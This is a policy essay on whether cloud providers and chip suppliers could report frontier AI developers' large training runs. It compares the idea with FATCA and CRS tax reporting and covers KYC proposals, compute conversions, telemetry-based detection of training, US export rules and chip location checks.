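In the five-country comparison, reporting covers 54 to 70 percent of estimated offshore wealth, well short of the 90 percent that would count as near-universal for AI developers. Tax payments lag further behind where the authorities make little use of the reports. This is still a large change from before automatic exchange, when owners declared only about 10 percent of the wealth in tax havens. The wealth still hidden probably belongs mostly to people who can afford companies, advisers and a financial institution of their own.

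## Could cloud providers report the large training runs of their customers?

Many developers rent the thousands of specialised chips that a leading model needs from a compute provider, either a small specialist or one of the big cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The provider signs a contract with the developer, bills it and records what it uses, much as a bank does with a depositor. It could report this information to a government.

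### What the proposals would collect

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks on any customer who used more than a set amount of compute. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and changing it as training methods improved.

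The provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors' names. It would also collect each beneficial owner's name, birth date, nationality, home address and official identity number. Egan and Heim borrowed a US definition of beneficial owner that covers anyone who controls a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Four people with equal shares would therefore all count, although a bank need not name them under the CRS. If there were five, only one who controlled the company would count. The customer would say in general terms what it wanted the compute for and whether it would sublet any. The provider would check the answers against official registers and watch for use that did not match them.

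The provider would report only "high-risk" customers to the government. These might be customers that are on US sanctions or export-control lists, have strong links to a country of concern, have no clear source of money, or ask for far more compute than today's best models need. This follows anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks report customers they suspect. An ordinary American start-up training a large model would pass the provider's checks, and the government might never hear of it. Near-universal disclosure would need something closer to the CRS, with a report on every customer above the threshold.

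Egan and Heim also drew a warning from the history of know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but a cloud scheme would cover a handful of providers and customers instead of millions of account holders.

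Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widened the idea and gave compute providers four roles.

- As a securer, the provider protects the developer's model and data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it stores information on who its customers are and how much compute they use.
- As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it, such as who they are, whether they are training a model and how much compute the training took.
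- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off service to customers that break the rules.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate duty from record keeping, because a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it. Disclosure would depend mostly on record keeping and verification. Enforcement could connect the provider to a register of developers. For example, a provider might refuse to supply compute above a threshold until the customer proved that it had notified the government, just as a US payer checks a foreign bank's FATCA number before paying in full. Providers can already close an account easily, but they cannot identify and shut down a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

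### Turning FLOP into chips and money

Laws count a training run in FLOP, but providers bill by the chip-hour. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022 that developers still rent, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run it manages about 4 × 10^14 useful ones, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. So

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600).

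A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. The rental costs below assume an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, since actual prices vary with contract length and demand.

| Size of run | H100 chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 7 hours | $174,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 29 days | $17 million |
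| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 289 days | $174 million |

A developer could finish the largest run in 29 days on 100,000 chips at the same cost. At $4 an hour, the 10^25 run would cost $28 million and the 10^26 run $278 million. These figures exclude failed runs, experiments and salaries.

Cloud reporting could work for training runs that cost $17 million, because few customers spend that much in a month and a provider's sales managers would already know them. It would be harder for runs of 10^23 FLOP, the size at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Plenty of universities, drug companies and film studios spend $174,000 on chips, so a provider looking for these runs would have to question many customers who have nothing to do with such models.

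Any rule would have to set the conversion from FLOP to chip-hours, because if providers chose their own, one might report a customer that another ignored. Heim and colleagues estimated that a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours, nearly double the figure in the table. Assuming that every chip runs at its peak speed would err on the side of reporting too many customers. The rule would also need a separate conversion for each type of chip, because newer chips do the same work in fewer hours.

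A cloud provider also can't tell from rented capacity alone whether a customer is doing a large training run. A developer that rents 100,000 H100s for a year has bought about 1.3 × 10^27 useful FLOP. It could use them for a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for none, if it spent the year answering users' questions with a model it had already trained. Heim and colleagues call the measurement of use "compute accounting" and point out that a customer's total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run. That limit is enough to put a customer on a list of possible developers.

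### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers already had most of the useful information.

| Information | Do providers have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
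| Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model design | No | Does not apply |

A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network probably means to train a large model, since other work seldom needs so many chips working together. Training keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the machines exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, receives questions and returns answers all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

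Customers usually order large clusters before they use them, so a provider could tell the authorities about a probable large run before it began. The EU's law also requires notice that early, but from the developer.

Heim and colleagues sketched how the checks might work. The provider would list the few chip configurations it sells that could train a frontier model and verify the identity of anyone who rented one. It would ask these customers what they planned to do, compare their answers with an automated analysis of how the machines behaved, and follow up if the two disagreed or the analysis was inconclusive.

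### How well software can recognise training

To run a model, a chip passes data through it once in the forward direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 kinds of work, including training, running models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.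 Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases, in which someone had deliberately disguised the training.

Even a 3 percent error rate could make most reports wrong, because most customers are not training frontier models. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, of whom ten are training. The software would flag all or nearly all of the ten, and about 30 of the others, so three out of four reports would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had already warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake went to a regulator. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because Rahman and Tajdari classified 30-second recordings and a provider could watch a customer for weeks. But the software may keep making the same mistake about an honest customer whose work resembles training.

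The largest machines in these tests had eight chips, about a thousandth of the number needed to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They took ten million readings a second and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They could distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to the software.

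Regulators are unlikely to attach a probe to every chip in a data centre, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter on the whole building could detect training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then pause at lower power to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. That rate drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a sonar method for following a tone whose frequency changes. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

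They also simulated eight ways of hiding the beat, and only one worked well. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In a small test on real hardware, this method nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model. If the same held at full scale, hiding a $17 million run would cost about another $16 million. That might not stop a government with a secret programme, but it would be a high price for a company that only wanted to avoid reporting.

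These results are weaker than they look because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and used their own model of how chips behave when they run AI systems for users. Other work with a steady rhythm can also be flagged, including large batches of questions that a company runs through a model overnight. When work is flagged, the provider should ask the customer about it, and the customer can usually answer.

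The reliability of the readings also depends on who controls the instruments. When a customer rents ordinary cloud servers, the provider controls the underlying machine and can trust its readings. Large AI customers often rent entire machines and have more control over them, so the provider may need separate measurements. A company that owns its data centre could alter the readings from every chip in it, and Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need tamper-resistant chips. An outside power meter would not need such chips, which makes it more useful for companies that train on their own hardware.

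### What the United States tried

The American effort began as a response to foreign hackers who were renting servers from American cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (proposed rule, reproduced by Justia, 2024).

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also made developers report their own large runs, extended reporting by intermediaries to AI. American cloud providers were to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, once the Commerce Department had written the rules. The order also made anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, report its existence and location.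 This last duty applied whether the owner rented the chips out or used them itself, so it came closest to covering companies that train on their own hardware. It would have told the government where the biggest clusters were, but not what they were used for.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, email and internet addresses, telephone numbers and means of payment (Lisa Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, 2025). The rule would not have covered American customers, who included most of the frontier developers at the time.

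i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to the department that the list of services covered had no coherent scope and that the standard for an adequate identity check was too vague. It also complained that the definition of a provider ignored which companies have access to customer information. This last objection is a serious one for any reporting scheme, because if a developer rents through a reseller, the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller's name.

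The reporting duty never took effect. The department stopped taking comments on the draft rule on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and two months later the draft was still unfinished, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The revocation left Trump's own 2021 order in place, but that order only told the department to propose rules and does not itself bind cloud companies. The department has since turned to the supply of chips, requiring a licence from 19 November 2026 for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

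### How much training happens on rented chips

Cloud reporting works only for developers that rent computing power, not for those that train on chips they or their parent company own. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place inside the companies with the largest data centres or in partnership with them.

By a rough count, a rule that covered only rented chips would have reached four of 11 large AI developers in 2025, or 36 percent, compared with the 90 percent that would count as near-universal. OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Moonshot mainly rented. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Alibaba trained mainly in their own data centres, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used chips that it or its parent, a hedge fund, owned. The share among all developers is probably higher, because smaller ones are more likely to rent. The share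 of compute is harder to guess, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users. Several companies also combine owning and renting. Meta has signed large rental contracts, and OpenAI has been planning data centres of its own.

Egan and Heim suggested that the definition of a compute provider could include a company that supplies itself. Heim and colleagues agreed that a developer should not escape reporting by calling its use of compute internal. But Google's data-centre staff would then be reporting on Google's AI laboratory, and both answer to the same chief executive. The same problem arises with shell banks. These reports would still be useful, because many people see a large cluster's records and could expose a lie, but they would not be third-party reporting.

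The market for rented chips is reasonably concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took roughly 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and a regulator could watch three companies closely. But specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Crusoe, which rent out little except AI chips, have grown very quickly. A developer that needs 10,000 chips for a month now has several providers to choose from, though still far fewer than the number of banks available to a depositor.

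Some specialist cloud providers depend heavily on a few customers. CoreWeave earned about 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Such a company has a strong reason to keep its main customer happy, and it may not know whose model is running if that customer lets someone else use the chips. Even a large provider could lose a lot by reporting a customer. At a 30 percent profit margin, a $174 million contract earns it $52 million, so a $1 million fine for failing to report would not deter it. The penalty would have to be many times larger, or put the provider's other business at risk, as FATCA's did for banks.

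Banks also rarely compete with their depositors, whereas Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models and rent chips to companies whose models compete with theirs. The three providers also own shares in some of those customers, Microsoft in OpenAI and both Amazon and Google in Anthropic. A provider might therefore look too closely at a rival's training run, or not closely enough at a run by a company it partly owns. Both problems would be less likely if providers automatically reported a fixed set of facts than if they had to report whatever seemed suspicious.

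### Privacy and the Constitution

Lu examines whether American courts would allow compute monitoring. She finds that the answer depends on what the government asks for.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and it covers a company's search of its customers' files only if the company is acting on the government's behalf. Courts have dealt with this mostly in cases about images of child abuse. Federal law requires internet companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan for them. A law that forced cloud companies to inspect training data would be harder to defend, since they promise their customers not to do this and would be doing it only because the government required it.

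A search also has to intrude on something people can reasonably expect to keep private. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that callers could not expect the numbers they dialled to stay private, because the telephone company recorded them for its own purposes. Lu thinks the same reasoning would cover how much compute a customer bought and the log of when it ran. The contents of encrypted files are different, since some lower courts have compared them to the contents of a closed container and the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital records. In 2018, for example, it ruled that the police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history. No court has yet decided whether customers can reasonably expect their training data in the cloud to stay private.

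Cloud companies could raise their own objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is not excessive. A requirement to report that a customer used 10,000 chips from March to April would probably pass this test. The 2024 draft also required someone to decide whether a model might help with cyberattacks. Lu argues that this is a demand for an opinion, which courts would examine much more strictly.

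Lu is most critical of any rule that would make a provider write software to break its own encryption. The FBI asked a court for something similar in 2016 to make Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it got into the phone another way and the court never settled the matter. Lu considers such an order compelled speech, though other scholars think code that merely performs a task is not speech.

She recommends relying only on usage figures and ordinary customer records. She accepts that this makes monitoring less useful, because a regulator learns less about how dangerous a model is. That loss matters little for the narrower aim of finding developers. An AI regulator that knew who had rented the chips could ask the developer about the model, as a tax authority does with a bank's customer.

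The US Constitution does not protect companies from other governments. In Europe the main constraint would be data protection law, which covers people much more than companies, as Heim and colleagues point out. It would still apply to the home addresses and birth dates of owners and directors.

### Trade secrets

Developers also object on commercial grounds, because a rival who knows the number of chips in a run and its starting date can estimate how large the next model will be, what it cost and roughly when it will appear. Egan and Heim expected a strong reaction from industry to any scheme that exposed sensitive information about cutting-edge models. They answered that providers could work from chip-hours, the type of cluster and the way its chips are connected, which customers already specify in their orders, without opening customers' files.

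That reply addresses concerns about the model's design, but the size and timing of the run are also secrets. A government could keep them confidential and publish only the developer's name, or publish them after the model's release, when they would be less useful to rivals. It would have to protect the files well, since a list of every large training run in progress would attract better-equipped thieves than most tax records do.

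A developer can split a training run between several providers, so the providers will also want to share information. Egan and Heim suggested a system for this but noted that American antitrust law may restrict it, since the providers compete. If every provider reported to one agency instead, the agency could add up each developer's use, and no provider would learn what a customer had bought from its rivals. The agency would need a common identifier, such as a developer's registration number, or it would have the same trouble matching names as the IRS.

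## Could chipmakers make the supply of chips depend on disclosure?

A developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it, but it still needs chips. Few firms supply them, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. Chip supply is therefore the closest equivalent in AI to the leverage behind FATCA. Foreign banks accepted American rules because they could not give up their income from American securities, and developers of large models likewise cannot do without advanced chips.

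### A narrow supply chain

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. In 2025 it took more than 80 percent of spending on AI chips sold on the open market, with AMD far behind. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mostly for their own data centres. Nvidia's share is nearer 60 percent in a count of all AI computing power that includes those chips.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures most of them. It earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. FATCA, by comparison, had to bring in hundreds of thousands of financial institutions.

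US export rules can cover chips that never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, applies a "foreign direct product rule" to chips made abroad. The rule covers a chip if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as every leading factory does. A Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip bound for Malaysia can therefore need an American licence. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

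The firms with the most control over supply know the least about who trains models.

| Stage | Typical firm | What it knows about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | TSMC | The chip's designer, and how many chips it ordered |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, AMD | The direct buyer, often a server maker, and the largest end customers |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro | The delivery address |
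| Data centre | CoreWeave, Microsoft | The customer and its hours of use |

FATCA had the same difficulty, since an American company paying interest to a Paris bank knows nothing about that bank's depositors. Congress solved it by making each participating bank apply the rule to the next bank in the chain. A chip scheme would need a similar chain, in which suppliers sold only to registered data centres, which in turn served only registered developers.

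### Conditions that chip sales already carry

The United States already uses parts of this chain. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data-centre chip. BIS (2026) describes three ways a factory could overcome this presumption, which involved a designer that BIS had approved, a designer that met set criteria, or an approved packaging company. This made factories gatekeepers for chip designers, and a designer that a factory could not vouch for might find nobody to make its chip.

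In 2024, BIS applied the idea to data centres by opening its Validated End User scheme to them, so that an approved data centre abroad could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* explains that the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to approve each applicant. The conditions could include assurances from the host government, on-site reviews, strict physical and computer security, and regular reports. BIS would then publish the name and location of each approved data centre in its regulations. This list resembles the IRS list of registered banks, but BIS meant to admit a few data centres after long scrutiny, while the IRS registers almost any bank that agrees to the terms.

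The most detailed conditions apply to sales to China. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 there. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it switched to judging each application on its merits, provided that the exporter could certify several things:

- The buyer has described its KYC procedures for keeping military and other prohibited users from renting the chips, and the exporter has passed the description to BIS.
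- BIS has a list of intended cloud users that are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
- The computing power of the model's exports to China is no more than half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment.
- Anyone who rents the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to a user missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

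The clause on weights comes closest to a condition about AI models. It limits who may receive a model, but nobody has to tell BIS that the model exists, how large it is or how its developer tested it. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year under the new policy, each taking about half an hour to fill in, not counting the checks behind it.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the firm is in another country, such as Indonesia. The controls therefore follow companies as well as places, much as FATCA follows American customers abroad. The requirement dates from November 2023, but companies had asked whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule. The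 guidance also let genuine data-centre operators continue, until further notice, to use and service chips they already had.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company could still rent chips that it could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore lawfully buy thousands of H100s and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen.

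The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that freedom by regulating the movement of the chips, but it does not quite reverse the old advice. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Suppliers, foreign factories and data centres all have to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

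"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system. A seller also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server, because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small American content does not apply.

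The rule also applies after a sale. If a data centre buys its chips for German customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese one, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

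A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. US-headquartered companies need no licence there as long as BIS receives reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. If carried out, that threat would hurt careful firms because of their government's failings, as the Financial Action Task Force's lists do.

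Congress has considered a more direct route, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreigners' access to restricted technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, which the Senate did not pass, and a second in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the second. The bill would still matter despite the November rule, because that rule applies only when someone exports a chip or changes its use abroad, and renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves neither. Only the abandoned 2024 draft rule would have made the provider identify that company.

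All these rules limit who may use chips. A French or Canadian developer can rent 50,000 H100s in Norway without anyone telling BIS, and a Chinese developer that gets a licence does not have to describe the model it trains.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12,000,000 TPP equals

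12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Those chips would cost about $23 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each, or about $1.4 million a month to rent at $2.50 an hour each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the limit. Setting the limit in TPP avoids one problem with chip-hours, which need a new conversion for each type of chip.

The table uses the same working speed for an H100 as the earlier estimates for cloud providers, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

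| Size of run | Time on 760 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | TPP of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 days | 32 | 0.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | 3,200 | 51 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 years | 32,000 | 510 million |

The limit would work well as a trigger for disclosing runs of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Such a run would take about a year on 760 H100s, and few developers would wait that long, so almost anyone training at that scale would rent far more. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast and FLOP counts ignore the length of the numbers, but half a year is still slow. The limit would miss most runs near 10^23 FLOP.

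A developer might also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. Whether those sites count as linked seems to depend on how their networks are set up, and the operators may not know about one another. To add up reports from all five, an agency would have to set the threshold for each site well below 12,000,000.

### What a licence would have to require

BIS could turn these conditions into disclosure requirements with fairly small changes to their wording. The January terms already require exporters to list intended cloud users, but only those connected to eight countries. BIS could remove that limit and add a size threshold to exclude small users. The condition might then read: "The operator will report each customer to which it provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, with the customer's registration number."

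That would identify developers. To learn about models, BIS would also have to ask for details such as the planned size and start date of any run above 10^25 FLOP and, later, the name of the finished model. Only the developer knows these facts for certain. The data centre could collect them from its customer as a condition of service and check them against its own usage records, as a bank does with a customer's declaration of tax residence.

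Judging every application separately would be slow, and a long queue would punish companies that had disclosed. FATCA avoided this by applying a penalty by default and exempting banks that registered. A chip rule could similarly require a licence for all large shipments, presume refusal, and exempt data centres that had agreed to report. BIS already uses a limited version of this approach in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries, where reports replace the licence for American companies.

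Export law does not cover domestic sales, so Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips to a data centre in Texas. Of the 11 large developers counted for cloud reporting, seven are American and do much of their training in the United States. Export conditions could reach the other four (Mistral, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek), but the three Chinese companies only to the extent that they use foreign chips. To cover the seven American developers, Congress would have to pass a law on domestic sales. The law could require Nvidia, AMD and other sellers to report every buyer of more than, say, 3,000 H100s or their equivalent. It would also have to cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC's records of how many chips it makes for each company could help to check reports on those chips.

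It is less clear whether existing law would support the export half. BIS wrote in January that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it take "any other action necessary" to carry out the act, as long as no other law prohibits that action, and that it can do so without first inviting public comment. But the act is meant to protect national security and foreign policy, and BIS justified the November rule by pointing to weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation by countries of concern. BIS would need a different justification for requiring a Canadian start-up to describe its model, such as the danger that someone could steal or misuse the model.

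In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined worldwide chip licensing with a new export control on the weights of certain closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the control on weights started at models trained with 10^26 operations, and trusted companies and countries would get easier access to chips if they accepted safety and security conditions. Industry and allied governments protested, and four months after the framework was issued, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally removed the framework, including the control on weights.

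The history of changing chip rules weakens the case for tying chip supply to disclosure as much as any legal doubt does. FATCA is a statute, so banks could build reporting systems knowing it would probably still exist in ten years. American chip rules changed direction in May 2025 and January 2026 and again in November. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the latest rule (BIS (2026)). A data-centre operator in Jakarta has little reason to spend money on a reporting system that the next rule might make pointless.

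### Nvidia as a police officer

Chip sellers have meanwhile started to police their customers themselves. In early November 2026, before the new rule appeared, Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to five people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The demand covered only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff made it without putting it in writing. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

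The limit was generous, since a cloud company with 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 to Chinese customers, more than 60 times the amount that now requires a licence. But Nvidia needed no law to impose it, and customers that depended on Nvidia for their next order had little choice but to accept. The episode shows that a chip designer can set conditions for companies several steps down the supply chain.

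After the rule came out, sellers of Nvidia chips made their conditions much tighter, telling specialist cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms, CNBC reported (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule allows smaller rentals without a licence and larger ones with one. But a seller gains nothing by relying on these allowances, because other buyers are waiting for the chips and a mistake could lose it the right to export. Foreign banks reasoned the same way when they closed the accounts of ordinary Americans, who brought them paperwork and little profit. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

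A disclosure rule would probably cause less of this, since a seller would only have to check a registration number, not guess who owns the customer. Some developers would still suffer, because sellers might prefer buyers with simpler paperwork to a university group or a start-up with complicated ownership. A condition given orally is also hard to challenge, so sellers should have to state their reasons in writing, and an authority should be able to overrule them.

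Nvidia's interests are also mixed. It designs its own AI models and has invested in some of its customers, including CoreWeave. It also relies on a few big buyers. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue, though direct customers are often server makers buying for someone else. While demand exceeds supply, refusing chips to a small cloud company costs Nvidia almost nothing, but refusing them to Microsoft or Meta over a missing form would cost it billions. Nvidia would do that only if the law left it no alternative.

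Nvidia also has an argument against such conditions. When reporters asked about the 51 percent demand, it said that America cannot win the AI race unless its infrastructure "wins worldwide", and that US policy encourages cloud companies to build their services on American technology. The argument applies to any such condition, because each new one makes rivals' chips more attractive. Today those rivals cannot supply enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's outside China. China is trying to change that, and has already barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money.

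### Checking where a chip is

Relying on a chain of sellers works only if the chips stay where the sellers sent them, and smugglers have moved large numbers elsewhere. The Chip Security Act was introduced in both the Senate and the House in May 2025. Within 180 days of becoming law, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This would give an intermediary a duty to report, but about chips rather than developers. The bill does not appear to have become law.

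The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the trusted computer measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

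If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that computer. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Relaying the signal through another machine only adds time, so a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close unless he extracts its key and puts a copy in Singapore. But a chip that is where its owner says it is can still fail the test, because a slow network makes it look farther away. The authority would need trusted computers near most data centres and would have to accept a margin of several hundred kilometres.

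Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software for checking where its chips are, which customers could choose to install. It has objected to built-in switches for turning chips off remotely, arguing that hackers would exploit them. A location check does not need such a switch, but buyers abroad may not believe that chips with the check lack one.

Location checks would support disclosure mainly by giving the regulator an inventory of chips. A check can establish that 20,000 chips are in Johor, but not who is renting them or whether they are training anything. If a data centre holds 20,000 advanced chips and reports no customer above the threshold, though, the regulator has a reason to ask what the chips are doing. It could ask the same of a company that trains on its own chips, which cloud reporting cannot cover.

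### Chips that are already sold

Control over chip sales gives the United States less continuing leverage than FATCA does. A foreign bank with $1 billion of US bonds receives interest every few months, so the United States can threaten it again with each payment. A buyer pays for a chip once and can use it for five years or more. Conditions in a new licence do not bind the owner of a chip exported last year, and the May 2026 guidance shows BIS's reluctance to interfere with chips already in use. The November rule goes further by requiring existing data centres to seek a licence for large Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's position on the legal status of earlier deployments as contestable.

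How much this matters depends on growth. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every *T* months and nobody scraps anything, the share bought under a new condition after *t* months is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*).

If the stock of computing power doubles every ten months, close to the pace of recent years, the new condition would cover 56 percent of it after one year, 81 percent after two, and more than 90 percent after about 33 months. If the stock doubled only every 20 months, reaching 90 percent would take more than five years.

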